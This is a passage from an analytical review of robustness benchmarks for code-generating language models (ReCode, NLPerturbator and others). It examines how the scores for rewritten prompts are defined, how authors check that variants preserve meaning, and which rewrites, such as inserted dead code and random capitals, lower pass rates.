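Later studies do not always combine rewrites in the same way. Rabbi and colleagues report one docstring score per model and language, which looks like an average over the ten rewrites. InCoder-1B solved 2% of their original Java tasks, which is three or four tasks. If a task counted as solved only when the model solved it under every rewrite, RD could only be a multiple of a third or a quarter. The reported RD is 88%, which fits an average of ten scores. Their docstring results therefore should not be compared directly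 with ReCode's family scores.

Rabbi and colleagues also scored the same programs under a milder rule, which counts a task as solved if at least three of the five variants pass. The table gives the RD on Java docstrings for two open models from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | All five variants must pass | Three of five must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-7B | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52% | 14% |

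Most of the drop disappears under the milder rule, because the models still solved the majority of the variants on many of the tasks behind the higher figures. Under this rule, Magicoder did slightly better on reformatted C++ code than on the original, with an RD of −2%. The stricter rule suits someone who needs the same result whatever the wording, while the milder one is closer to what a programmer would typically experience with one prompt.

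### The number of variants, samples and attempts

Adding variants can only lower RP, because each one is another chance to fail. Wang and colleagues tested CodeGen-16B with one to ten variants per random rewrite. RD and RR rose with the number of variants and then began to level off. They rose more for docstrings and partial code than for function names and formatting, because random rewrites of docstrings and partial code have more possible results. Since the computation needed grows in proportion to s, they recommend s = 5 as a compromise. RP scores are comparable only if they use the same s, so a "robust pass@1" reported without the number of variants can't be reliably compared with other results.

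The number of samples, n, affects the precision of the estimate. Wang and colleagues repeated the HumanEval test with sampling at temperature 0.2 and one variant per rewrite:

| RD of CodeGen-16B | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 55.3% | 54.5% | 53.3% |
| Function name | 36.2% | 41.4% | 40.4% |
| Partial code | 60.9% | 56.8% | 55.2% |
| Format | 39.1% | 35.0% | 34.4% |

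Results from a single sample were within about six percentage points of results from a hundred samples. If two models each wrote only one program per prompt, a difference of a few points between them may therefore mean very little.

With one variant per rewrite, the docstring RP in this run was between 0.128 and 0.143. The main test used five variants of each random rewrite and had a docstring RP of 0.128. The comparison is rough because the main test used greedy decoding, but it suggests that much of the docstring drop comes from requiring success on ten different rewrites, and less from repeating the random ones.

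When Wang and colleagues raised k with n fixed at 100, RD stayed about the same and RR rose. They explain that more attempts increase the ordinary pass rate and RP by a similar proportion, so their ratio hardly changes. The formula doesn't guarantee a stable RD. If a model solves a task with probability 0.5 on the original prompt and 0.25 on its only variant, RD is 50% at k = 1 but about 6% at k = 10, because ten attempts are nearly always enough on either prompt. At a temperature of 0.2, a model's attempts tend to resemble each other, which may be why extra attempts barely reduced RD for CodeGen.

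A more serious problem is that, with sampling, a high RR at large k is poor evidence that a rewrite has affected the model. If the "variant" is an exact copy of the original prompt and the model has a 0.5 chance of solving it, a loss and a gain each have a probability of 0.25 in any round, so RR at k = 1 is 0.5. At k = 10, at least one loss is almost certain, and so is at least one gain. RR adds the two probabilities and comes to about 1.89, or 189%, even though the prompt has not changed.

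The RR values in the sampling test also seem to follow a different rule from those in the main test. At n = 1, RR equals the ordinary pass rate minus RP in all four families. For docstrings, it is 15.9%, or 0.287 minus 0.128. Under the published definition, this would mean the model gained no tasks, but it gained about 29 in the main test. Wang and colleagues may have counted a gain here only if every variant passed. Whatever the reason, the 15.9% should not be compared with the 35.4% from the main test.

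### What each score rewards

A model can raise its RP by becoming more robust or by solving more tasks. RP is the most useful of the three metrics for choosing a model, because it gives the share of tasks that the model solves reliably. It is less suitable for comparing the robustness of a strong model and a weak one, because the strong model solves more tasks before any rewriting and usually still solves more after it.

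RD corrects for the starting point, but it becomes unstable when a model solves few tasks. InCoder-1B solved 17 HumanEval tasks with the original prompts and four with every docstring variant, so each lost task added about six percentage points to its RD. For CodeGen-16B, which solved 50 with the original prompts, each lost task added two points. RD can also improve without benefiting users, if the ordinary pass rate falls because the model no longer solves tasks that it used to solve with the original prompt but not with every variant.

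RR measures consistency, so a model that never solves anything has a perfect RR of zero. In ReCode's docstring test, for example, GPT-J had the lowest RR of the nine models, at 11.0%, but it solved only 20 of the original prompts and only six tasks on every variant.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting all three scores, and the best model in their tests depends on the score used. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* compares models by RP first, then by RD, and uses RR only if both are similar. This order makes sense for practical use because RR alone can favour a model that hardly works. RR is still worth publishing because RP and RD don't show the gains in the CodeGen example.

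### Average pass rates

Many studies use the ordinary pass rate on the rewritten prompts instead of the worst case. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* and *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) both report a score called Relative Degradation:

Relative Degradation = (pass@k on original prompts − pass@k on rewritten prompts) / pass@k on original prompts

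Relative Degradation shares the abbreviation RD with Robust Drop but can be far lower. Suppose a model solves 100 original prompts, each with five variants, and fails exactly one variant of each. Relative Degradation is 20% because the model solves four-fifths of the rewritten prompts. Robust Drop is 100% because the model fails a variant of every task.

An average also cannot be converted into a worst-case score. If a model fails 5% of the variants of the tasks it originally solved, the failures may all belong to the same 5% of tasks, or each may belong to a different task. With five variants per task, the model could lose anywhere from 5% to 25% of those tasks under worst-case scoring, and with 38 variants, anywhere from 5% to 100%.

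For *NLPerturbator*, Chen and colleagues scored each type of text rewrite separately, using ordinary pass@1 estimated from 15 programs per prompt. The largest relative fall they found was 21.2%. The 58% fall for CodeGen-16B comes from a score that requires success on ten types of rewrite at once. The two studies also tested different models, so comparing these figures doesn't show whether one set of rewrites is easier than the other.

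Averages work well for measuring whether a repair makes a model more robust. *CREME* (2025), which edits a model's internal weights, reports how much of the gap between pass rates on original and rewritten prompts the edit closes. This score reflects partial progress, whereas RP wouldn't change if the edited model solved four variants of a task instead of one but still failed the fifth.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability in Code LLMs*, had a language model rewrite HumanEval descriptions in the style of programmers with different moods and personalities, such as a frustrated beginner. They tested 14 models with 16 programs per prompt and defined a stability score called elasticity. Its full version compares the original prompt with each variant separately:

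elasticity = 1 − average of |score on original − score on variant|

The score on a prompt is the share of programs that pass, with more weight on programs to which the model assigned a higher probability. For models whose probabilities aren't available, a simpler version averages the pass rates of all variants and compares this average with the original prompt's pass rate. If a model solves the original prompt half the time, always solves half of the variants and never solves the others, the simpler version gives a perfect 1, because the variants also average 0.5. The full version gives 0.5 if every program has the same weight.

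Ma and colleagues combine the elasticity at three strengths of rewriting into one number, which they describe as running from 0 to 1. Their printed formula divides a weighted sum by nine although the weights add up to six, so a perfectly stable model would score only 0.67. The best model's 0.646 is therefore close to the maximum. As with RR, weak models can look stable because their pass rates are already low and can't fall much further. Python-Code-13B scored 0.606 with a pass rate of 28%, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored about 0.40 with a pass rate of 82%.

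### Scores based on similar output

Some studies compare the programs' code instead of testing it. *Code Roulette* uses TSED, which represents each program as a tree of its statements and expressions. TSED scores the similarity of two programs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), based on how many edits would turn one tree into the other. Each model wrote five programs for the original prompt and five for the altered prompt, and the final score is the average over all 25 pairs.

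This measures how similar the programs' structures are, not whether any of the programs work. A `for` loop and a `while` loop can behave identically but have different trees, and changing `<` to `<=` barely alters a program's tree but can make it fail. A set of programs can therefore have a low similarity score and a perfect RP, or a high similarity score and an RP of zero.

The score also needs a baseline, because a model may write different programs for the same prompt. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similarity of about 0.9 between programs for identical prompts, while Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 were less consistent. On 22 open-ended tasks that the researchers wrote, similarity was about 0.7 before they changed the prompts. A score of 0.6 after a rewrite would be a large drop from 0.9 but a small one from 0.7.

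Similarity scores have the practical advantage of needing no unit tests. The open-ended tasks include games and simulations, which have many acceptable solutions and no single expected output. Structural differences can also matter in themselves, since a programmer has to read and maintain the model's code. The researchers recommend adding functional tests to separate harmless variety from changes that break the program.

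## How do authors check that a rewrite leaves the task unchanged?

A failure on a variant counts against the model even if the rewrite changed the task or made it impossible. Benchmark developers therefore check their variants, but each method misses some errors.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People compare the variant with the original | Wrong words, lost conditions, unnatural text | Small errors in code, rare errors outside the sample |
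| Embedding similarity | Text that differs greatly from the original | A single wrong word that reverses a condition |
| CodeBLEU | Large changes in the structure of code | A wrong comparison sign |
| A language model compares the two | The same kinds as people, in larger samples | Damage that the model reads past |
| Running both versions of the code | Any difference on the chosen inputs | Differences on other inputs |
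| Proving that a code rewrite is safe | Any difference in behavior | None, if the conditions of the proof hold |

The last two work only for code.

### Human ratings in ReCode

Wang and colleagues drew 100 pairs from MBPP and 50 from HumanEval, each consisting of an original prompt and one variant. Five software engineers scored every pair 1 if the variant preserved the meaning exactly, 0.5 if it changed the meaning slightly and 0 if it changed it totally. The researchers recruited the engineers online, screened them with a coding interview and trained them in a trial round.

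The average rating was 0.92 on both benchmarks. This could mean that 16% of the ratings were "slightly changed" or, much worse, that 8% were "totally changed". It is easier to interpret the finding that for 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five raters chose "exactly preserved". With only 150 pairs, the true share could plausibly be between 84% and 94%.

The sample mixes all kinds of rewrite, and Wang and colleagues don't report results for each kind separately. Swapping in a synonym is much more likely to change a task than adding a blank line. If the pairs were spread evenly over the 28 rewrites, about 54 of them had a rewritten docstring. In the worst case, all 15 pairs without a majority for "exactly preserved" were among those 54, and the error rate for docstrings would be 28%.

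The raters agreed moderately well. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, with 0 meaning the level expected by chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For meaning, kappa was 0.66 on HumanEval, 0.46 on MBPP and 0.52 overall. The published 95% interval for the overall value, 0.515 to 0.528, looks far too narrow for a sample of 150 pairs.

In a separate test, the raters saw 150 originals and 150 variants in random order and judged how natural each one looked. The originals scored 0.92 on both benchmarks, while the variants scored 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP. Typos, swapped letters and random capitals caused most of the drop. The raters agreed less in this test, with an overall kappa of 0.36 for the variants. Wang and colleagues call their raters' agreement "moderate", but 0.36 is only "fair" on a widely used scale. They attribute the disagreement to people's different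 preferences for code.

How natural a rewritten prompt sounds is a poor guide to whether it has kept its meaning, because a fluent prompt can describe the wrong function and one full of typos can still be clear.

### Similarity scores

Wang and colleagues also computed automatic scores. For docstrings and function names, they used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then measured the similarity between the embeddings of the original and the rewrite, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. The average similarity for docstrings was 0.93 on HumanEval and 0.92 on MBPP, and for function names it was 0.80 and 0.81.

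Some harmless changes get very low similarity scores. The function names `intersperse` and `intErspErse` differ only in capital letters but score 0.21. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of context in a single word, since `has_close_elements` and `has_ClosE_Elements` score 1.0. A simpler explanation may be that their program, which splits each name into words before embedding it, treated the capitals in `intErspErse` as the starts of new words and produced "int Ersp Erse". The embedding model itself seems to ignore capitals, since docstrings with random capitals also score 1.00.

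A high similarity score doesn't show that the task is unchanged either. On HumanEval, docstrings with words replaced by synonyms averaged 0.88, and docstrings with typos averaged 0.87. These averages are nearly equal, although a wrong synonym can change the task and a reader can usually correct a typo. Changing "at least 4 characters" to "at most 4 characters" would probably leave the similarity high, because the rest of the sentence stays the same.

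To check rewrites of partial code and formatting, the researchers used two parts of CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity between programs. One compares the programs' syntax trees, and the other compares how values pass from one variable to another. On HumanEval, the code rewrites averaged 0.95 for syntax and 0.94 for data flow. Rewrites that insert dead code scored lower, with 0.85 and 0.79 on HumanEval and 0.72 and 0.67 on MBPP, because the inserted block adds structure and variables even though it doesn't change what the program does.

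CodeBLEU can also miss a real error. For example, a faulty rewrite that changed `a < b` to `b < a` would reverse the condition but keep the same variables in almost the same structure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CodeBLEU is imperfect and consider human evaluation generally more reliable than automatic scores.

### Reading every variant

For *NLPerturbator*, Chen and colleagues checked all 12,411 of their variants (21 for each of 591 tasks). Two of the researchers independently judged whether each variant was "effective" and "natural". A variant was effective if the program had made the intended type of change in the English part of the prompt. It was natural if it looked natural and could occur in practice. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.74.

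| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Natural | 86.6% | 91.8% |

Neither figure directly measures whether a variant still asks for the same function. In one task about odd numbers, the program replaced "odd" with "queer". The researchers counted this variant as effective because "queer" is a dictionary synonym of "odd", even though it ruins the description. In another task, the paraphrasing program only deleted the word "the" and the final full stop. The researchers counted that variant as ineffective because it wasn't a paraphrase, although its meaning was unchanged.

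The naturalness check indirectly catches many changes of meaning, since a wrong synonym usually sounds wrong. Only 21.3% of the synonym variants on HumanEval and 41.2% on MBPP looked natural. Nearly all the surveyed programmers had called synonym replacement realistic, but people pick synonyms that fit the sentence.

Other errors sound natural. More than 98% of the variants with deleted prepositions passed the naturalness check on both benchmarks, but Romanou and colleagues found in their own tests that deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. A reader judging whether a sentence sounds natural can easily miss that it now has two possible meanings.

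The percentages describe the program's output before Chen and colleagues corrected it. Going by the naturalness rates alone, they had to edit about 1,200 prompts. In the task about odd numbers, they restored "odd" and replaced "product" with "multiplication" instead. The models therefore received better prompts than the ones rated in the table, although the researchers do not report how many of the final prompts preserved the original meaning.

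Wang and colleagues measured the quality of a sample of ReCode's variants, but they don't describe removing or correcting faulty ones. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, hosts ReCode's HumanEval variants and describes them as automatically generated.

### Language models as judges

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues treat a variant as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to find it is missing. This is more precise than asking whether two texts mean the same thing, because changes of tone or style don't matter.

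They applied this test to the four types of rewrite that seemed most likely to change the task: typos, deleted function words such as "of", merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 variants of each type on each of six benchmarks, or 2,400 in all. Five failed, so 99.8% passed. In some of the failures, a phrase such as "greater than" had been split or altered.

Three human experts also judged 35 variants for each combination of rewrite and benchmark, 840 in total. GPT-5 agreed with them 94.0% of the time, which Romanou and colleagues take as support for the automatic judgments. If this figure refers to the yes-or-no judgment of whether a variant was acceptable, it is weaker support than it seems, because GPT-5 rejected almost nothing. Nearly all the disagreements would then be variants that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted, so the experts may have found about 6% of the variants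 faulty, compared with GPT-5's 0.2%.

The experts' agreement with each other also suggests that they rejected more than 0.2% of the variants. They gave the same answer 89.2% of the time, but two people who each reject only 0.2% would agree on at least 99.6%. Romanou and colleagues don't report how many variants the experts rejected, so we can't check this directly. One possible reason for a gap between the experts and GPT-5 is that GPT-5 is good at reading damaged text and may recover words that a person finds unclear.

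The six benchmarks in this check appear to be the multiple-choice ones, so the 99.8% doesn't apply to HumanEval. Unlike answering a multiple-choice question, writing a function requires a model to reuse names from the prompt as well as understand the text. On HumanEval, word-level rewrites cut the pass rate of the open model Qwen-32B from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues explain that models copied the damaged words into their programs, writing `numbe r` where valid code needs `number`. ReCode's list of protected words is meant to prevent this kind of damage.

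Three experts scored GPT-4o's paraphrases from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and about 98% of the scores were 4 or 5. The researchers had included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check whether the experts would use the lower scores consistently. Few robustness studies include such a control, although it is an easy way to find out what raters miss. GPT-4o also rated the paraphrases and matched the experts' rounded average 83.3% of the time. Its ratings are weaker evidence than the experts', because a model that misinterpreted a question while paraphrasing it may repeat the mistake when judging the paraphrase.

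### Testing and proving that code is equivalent

All these checks depend on how someone interprets a text, which is unavoidable for docstrings because they can't be executed. The closest substitute for execution is to give programmers only the variant, ask them to solve it and run the unit tests on their programs. If the programs pass, the variant probably contains enough information, but a failure may only mean that the task is hard.

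Developers can check a code rewrite by running the original and the variant on the same inputs and comparing the results. ReCode's partial code is unfinished, but developers could add the rest of the reference solution to the rewritten part, renaming variables where necessary, and run the unit tests. Developers of a repository benchmark can also run a project's existing tests on each variant. ReCode reports ratings and similarity scores for its code rewrites but no test of this kind.

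Such a test would find errors that a human reader is likely to overlook. ReCode fills its dead code with statements from nearby lines, and the partial code of `remove_Occ` contains a `break`, which ends a loop. Suppose the program copied that `break` into an `if False:` block before the loop:

```python
if False:
    break
for i in range(len(s)):
    ...
```

Python doesn't allow `break` outside a loop, so it would reject the entire function even though the block never runs, and no model's completion could solve this variant.

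Tests can reveal a difference between the original code and the rewrite, but ruling one out for every input generally takes a proof. No general procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent, but a benchmark only needs proofs for its own rewrites. Most formatting changes are easy to prove safe, because if Python's parser produces the same syntax tree before and after the change, the two versions must behave identically. Renaming a variable is safe if the new name isn't already in use and the rewrite changes every occurrence.

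Other rewrites are safe only under certain conditions. Swapping the sides of a comparison between two numbers is always safe if the operator is flipped to match, as when `a < b` becomes `b > a`, but swapping the sides of an `and` is not always safe. Python checks the left side first, so `i < len(s) and s[i] == ch` stops before it reads past the end of the string, while the reverse order can crash.

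Switching from `for` to `while` can also change what the code does. A `while` loop usually increases its counter on the last line of the loop. If an earlier line runs `continue`, which jumps to the next round, the loop skips the increase and may run forever. The counter's final value can also change. After `for i in range(3)` finishes, `i` is 2, but after the usual `while` version, `i` is 3. A check of the loop's result would miss this difference, which matters for partial code. If the model's half of the function uses `i`, the same continuation can be right in one version and wrong in the other. A proof for partial code therefore has to cover every variable that the rest of the function could read.

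### Doubtful variants and the examples in the prompt

ReCode's illustrations include some questionable docstrings. In the MBPP task about finding words of at least four letters, the synonym rewrite contains the phrase "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain". The program replaced "string" with "chain" and "are" with "equal", which is a synonym of "are" only in sentences like "two and two are four". A programmer could guess what the sentence means, but it no longer states the task properly.

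Translating the same task into German and back causes a subtler problem. The new version has the phrase "all words in a string at least 4 characters long", so the length could now describe the string instead of the words.

A rewrite can also improve a prompt. The original description of the MBPP task `test_distinct` contains the phrase "are different from each other are not", where the second "are" should be "or". Translating the description into another language and back produced a clear instruction to check whether all numbers differ from each other. InCoder-6B, an open model from 2022, solved the task with the garbled original but failed with the clear version. Its second program returned `True` when some numbers were the same, the reverse of the correct behavior.

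The docstring rewrites change only the description, not the examples, so the prompt often still determines the task. One of the examples for `test_distinct` gives `True` for the list 1, 5, 7, 9, but InCoder's second program returns `False` for it. The HumanEval task `truncate_number` asks for the decimal part of a number, and the variant with typos refers to the "decimal pert" and to an integer "smeller" than the number. CodeGen-16B wrote a program that returns the number unchanged, although the example gives 0.5 for 3.5. In both cases, the examples alone are enough to rule out the model's program.

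Examples don't always replace a damaged description. The function `remove_Occ` should remove the first and last occurrence of a character, and its prompt has three examples:

- "hello" without "l" becomes "heo"
- "abcda" without "a" becomes "bcd"
- "PHP" without "P" becomes "H"

The character occurs exactly twice in each of the three examples, so a function that removes every occurrence would give the same results. If a rewrite garbled "first and last", a model could not recover the meaning from the examples. This would not affect the MBPP score, because the same examples are the task's three unit tests, and the wrong function would pass them. HumanEval has tests that the prompt doesn't show, and the extended tests that Rabbi and colleagues use are even stricter. A benchmark with better tests therefore depends more on accurate descriptions. Examples also can't make up for partial code that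 is invalid.

### How a small error rate affects worst-case scores

Under Robust Pass, a single unsolvable variant is enough to lose a task. If a share q of the variants is unsolvable and the faults are independent, the share of tasks with at least one unsolvable variant among s is

1 − (1 − q)ˢ

With q = 10% and s = 5, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A model that solved every solvable prompt would have an RP of only 59%, although its average pass rate on the variants would be 90%. The problem grows with the number of variants, and ReCode has 38 docstring variants per task:

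| Unsolvable variants | Tasks affected, 5 variants | Tasks affected, 38 variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1% | 7% |
| 2% | 10% | 54% |
| 6% | 27% | 90% |
| 10% | 41% | 98% |

Real faults are unlikely to be independent. If a description contains the word "string" several times, for example, the synonym program has several chances to introduce a fault in every variant. With five variants per task and a fault rate of 10%, the share of affected tasks could range from 10%, if all the faults fall on the same tasks, to 50%, if each falls on a different task.

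On these numbers alone, faulty variants could explain all of CodeGen-16B's 58% RD on HumanEval docstrings. A perfectly robust model would have the same RD if 2.3% of the variants were unsolvable and the faults were independent.

The results for individual rewrites are evidence against this explanation. Random capital letters almost never change the task a docstring describes, but they alone made the model fail 21 of the 50 tasks it had solved. The other nine rewrites added only eight failures. Faulty descriptions can therefore account for at most about eight of the 29 failures, and without them the RD would still be at least 42%.

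The same results suggest that most of the rewrites that lacked a majority for "exactly preserved" in ReCode's human evaluation were still solvable. If 10% of the docstring variants had been unsolvable, independently of each other, all 38 variants would have been solvable for only about three of the 164 tasks, but CodeGen-16B solved all 38 for 21 tasks. Either the unsolvable variants were concentrated in a few tasks, or many of the changes that raters noticed left enough information to write the correct function.

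## How far do pass rates fall, and which rewrites cause it?

ReCode's first results, from December 2022, cover nine open models with between one and 16 billion parameters: six versions of CodeGen, two sizes of InCoder, and GPT-J. The scores are old but still useful, because Wang and colleagues published them separately for every rewrite and every model, so readers can see which rewrites lowered the pass rates.

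The table gives the average Robust Drop (RD) of the nine models when a task counts as solved only if the model solves every variant in the family.

| Family | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Partial code | 72.6% | 93.4% |
| Docstring | 60.7% | 75.3% |
| Formatting | 43.3% | 45.7% |
| Function name | 41.6% | 46.6% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to changes in "syntax", their name for the partial-code family, but the results for single rewrites support a much narrower conclusion.

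### One rewrite accounts for the "syntax" result

Before any rewriting, the Python version of CodeGen-16B solved 90 of the 164 HumanEval tasks when the prompt included half of the solution. The second column below shows how many tasks it solved on every variant of each code rewrite. The other columns are averages over all nine models, calculated from the published scores.

| Code rewrite | Tasks solved by CodeGen-16B | Average RD, HumanEval | Average RD, MBPP |
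|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 26 | 72% | 93% |
| Random variable name | 77 | 29% | 33% |
| Variable renamed `VAR_0` | 81 | 9% | 13% |
| Swapped comparison | 84 | 6% | 0% |
| Variable name from CodeBERT | 85 | 9% | 6% |
| `for` and `while` switched | 88 | 11% | 10% |

On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B and five other models each have the same score for all six rewrites together as for dead code alone. The other rewrites caused the remaining three models to fail only one or two more tasks.

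The results are better described as high sensitivity to inserted dead code than as a general problem with understanding syntax. Switching a loop from `for` to `while` changes the structure of the code more than any other rewrite in the table except dead code, yet CodeGen-16B solved only two fewer tasks after the switch. Apart from dead code, the most harmful code rewrite is the random variable name, and six of the ten docstring rewrites cause larger average falls than it does on both benchmarks.

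Wang and colleagues don't report a combined score for the five milder code rewrites, which could be well above any of their individual scores. For example, small falls from rewriting function names add up to a large one, as discussed below.

Random variable names such as `z5` did about three times as much damage as `VAR_0`, although neither describes the variable. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because a model has to succeed with all five random names but with only one `VAR_0`. The damage also depended heavily on the model. On HumanEval, the two InCoder models lost more than half of their solved tasks under random names, while the three Python versions of CodeGen lost between 9% and 19%.

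### Is it the same task after a dead loop?

The HumanEval task `change_base` asks for a function that converts a number `x` to another base and returns the result as text. The first half of the reference solution creates an empty string and opens a loop. In one variant, ReCode's program put a dead loop after these two lines, so the code in the prompt ended like this:

```python
ret = ""
while x > 0:
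    for _i_3 in range(0):
        return ret
```

The inner loop runs zero times, so its `return` never runs. To finish the function, the model has to go back to the level of the `while` loop, add the next digit to `ret`, divide `x` by the base and, after the loop, return the result. CodeGen-16B completed the function correctly before the dead loop was added, but afterward it wrote an empty line and stopped. The resulting code never changes `x`, so it runs forever on any positive number.

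The task is unchanged under ReCode's definition for code. The dead loop doesn't affect what the program does, and the second half of the reference solution still completes the program without changes.

The objection is that CodeGen was not instructed to repair or complete anything. It continues text, and in human-written code `return ret` very often ends a function. Stopping there is a reasonable guess about how the text continues, even though it fails the task. A programmer who found such a loop in a half-written function would probably delete it, but a model that only adds text at the end can't do that.

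Both points seem right, and they matter for different uses. Someone who relies on automatic completion needs a model that can tell a `return` that can never run from one that can, so the failure is real. But it occurs on prompts that hardly anyone writes, and it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a function that a colleague had written in a different style.

The position of the dead code seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues observe that dead code misleads models especially when they have to start writing directly after it. Random placement makes it likely that at least one of five variants will end in dead code. If the program chose between the three possible positions in `change_base` with equal probability, the chance would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. With six lines of partial code and seven positions, it would still be 54%. Failing one such variant is enough to lose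 the task. Position can't be the whole explanation, though, because CodeGen-16B still had an RD of 55% in the sampling test, which used only one variant of each code rewrite.

Blank lines fit the same pattern. Adding one between the docstring and the code lowered the average HumanEval score by 3%, compared with 11% for adding one after the last line of code, where the model starts generating. On MBPP, the drops were 7% and 20%, respectively.

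Some of the dead-code variants may also have been impossible. Wang and colleagues illustrate the rewrite with the invalid version of `remove_Occ` from the previous section, which has a `break` outside any loop. They don't report how many variants have this fault. It can arise only where the nearby code contains a statement like `break` or `continue`, so it probably explains a small part of the fall. Counting the faulty variants would be easy and would settle the question.

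### Damaged letters and changed words in docstrings

Docstrings are the family with the second-largest falls, and here the damage is spread over several rewrites.

| Docstring rewrite | Average RD, HumanEval | Average RD, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 45% | 50% |
| Added or deleted spaces | 41% | 44% |
| Replaced synonyms | 39% | 58% |
| Typos | 36% | 48% |
| Swapped letters | 32% | 39% |
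| Inserted synonyms | 32% | 44% |
| Translation into German and back | 15% | 4% |
| Plurals and verb forms | 10% | 11% |
| Future tense | 7% | 2% |
| Past tense | 3% | 1% |

Grammatical errors had little effect. With a docstring such as "Writes a functions to found all word", models still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks as with the original. Random capitals were the most harmful docstring rewrite on HumanEval, even though a person can still read every word. This is probably because language models read text in tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while "fUnctiOn" splits into several unfamiliar ones. Typos, swapped letters and stray spaces also split words, whereas wrong verb forms replace one ordinary word with another.

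Differences in the number of variants exaggerate the contrast between broken words and odd grammar. All six rewrites in the upper part of the table have five variants per task, while translation and the two changes of tense have one. But changes to plurals and verb forms also have five variants and are still among the mildest, so the scoring doesn't fully explain the contrast.

Replacing words with synonyms is the hardest docstring rewrite on MBPP but only the third-hardest on HumanEval. It is also the rewrite most likely to change the task, as when "string" becomes "chain". MBPP gives a model less context for working out the original meaning. Chen and colleagues report in *NLPerturbator* that descriptions average 18 words in the hand-checked part of MBPP, compared with 47 in HumanEval. In a one-sentence description, a wrong noun may remove the only mention of what the function works on.

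Wang and colleagues instead attribute the larger falls on MBPP to its more varied coding style, including code indented by a single space. If this were the main cause, formatting changes should produce a large gap between the two benchmarks, but they produce one of the smallest (43.3% against 45.7%). Switching the indentation to tabs even raised the average MBPP score slightly, and InCoder-6B solved 12% more tasks. Unusual indentation in the original prompts may have lowered that model's score.

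### Mild rewrites that add up

Changing a function name from one naming style to the other lowered the average score by 3% on HumanEval and 1% on MBPP. Indenting with tabs lowered it by 3% on HumanEval, and splitting the longest line of code lowered it by 4% on each benchmark. By these averages, models in 2022 already handled ordinary differences in style well.

Gains and losses on individual tasks can cancel out in the average pass rate. On MBPP, CodeGen-16B solved 396 tasks with the original function names and 397 after the naming style changed. It failed 34 tasks it had previously solved, roughly one in twelve, including the `removeLowercase` example, and solved 35 it had previously failed.

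These losses accumulate when a family's score requires success on every rewrite. None of the six function-name rewrites has an average RD above 10% on MBPP, but the family's average is 46.6%. For CodeGen-16B, the largest single fall was 6%, and the combined fall was 31%. Each rewrite makes the model fail a few different tasks, and newly solved tasks don't count unless the model also solves them under all the other rewrites. Much of the 46.6% therefore reflects tasks that the models could only just solve and might fail after almost any change to the prompt.

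The 16-billion-parameter Python version of CodeGen solved more tasks than the 2-billion-parameter version, both before and after rewriting, but lost about the same share of them. Averaged over the four families and both benchmarks, its RD was 51%, compared with 50% for the smaller model.

### Realistic text changes and smaller falls

ReCode found that small changes affect code generation, and Rabbi and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GitHub Copilot by Mastropaolo and colleagues as further evidence of this. *NLPerturbator* (2024) reported a smaller effect. In it, Chen and colleagues tested six open models, most of them from 2023, on hand-corrected prompts with 18 single rewrites and three combinations. The table shows the models' pass@1 on the original prompts and their average over all 21 types of rewritten prompt.

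| Model | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, rewritten | MBPP, original | MBPP, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 16.1% | 15.2% | 19.7% | 19.2% |
| Code Llama | 30.5% | 29.4% | 49.6% | 48.5% |
| CodeGeeX2 | 33.2% | 31.9% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 33.4% | 32.2% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| StarCoder | 33.9% | 33.3% | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| WizardCoder | 43.9% | 43.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% |

Every model did slightly worse, and none lost much. The average relative fall is 2.8% on HumanEval and 1.9% on MBPP.

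The paper's summary gives higher figures, "4.8% to 6.1% on average". These are the average falls on the two benchmarks for a single rewrite, which turns an instruction into a question ("Can you write a function…?"). This rewrite lowered pass rates the most on MBPP, but four others lowered them slightly more on HumanEval: spaces inside words, reworded sentences, keyboard typos, and typos combined with missing letters. Questions also caused the largest single fall in the study, 21.2%, when InCoder dropped from 19.7% to 15.6% on MBPP. InCoder, from 2022, was by far the weakest of the six models.

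Individual failures can still be striking. WizardCoder was asked for a function to find whether the parity of a number is odd, and wrote one that returned `True` for odd numbers. When the same request began with "Can you", its function returned `True` for even numbers. StarCoder was asked for code that counts the distinct characters in a text, ignoring case. When a rewrite repeated the word "it" in the description, the model left out the step that converts the text to lowercase.

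The contrast with ReCode is partly due to how heavily each study changes the prompt. Extra capitals lowered the average HumanEval pass rate from 31.8% to 31.5% in this study and did not change the MBPP average. In one published example, the only change is from "list" to "List". ReCode capitalizes letters with a probability of 35%, which breaks up most of the words.

Hand correction probably also matters for synonyms. Chen and colleagues repaired the many substitutions that sounded wrong, and the six models then averaged 31.2% on HumanEval, a relative fall of about 2%. (The paper prints this average as 18.3%, which can't be right, because five of the six models scored above 29%.) ReCode's uncorrected synonyms had an average RD of 39%. The scoring rules also differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of bad synonyms, but it is a reason to distrust large falls from unchecked word substitution.

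### Java, C++ and JavaScript

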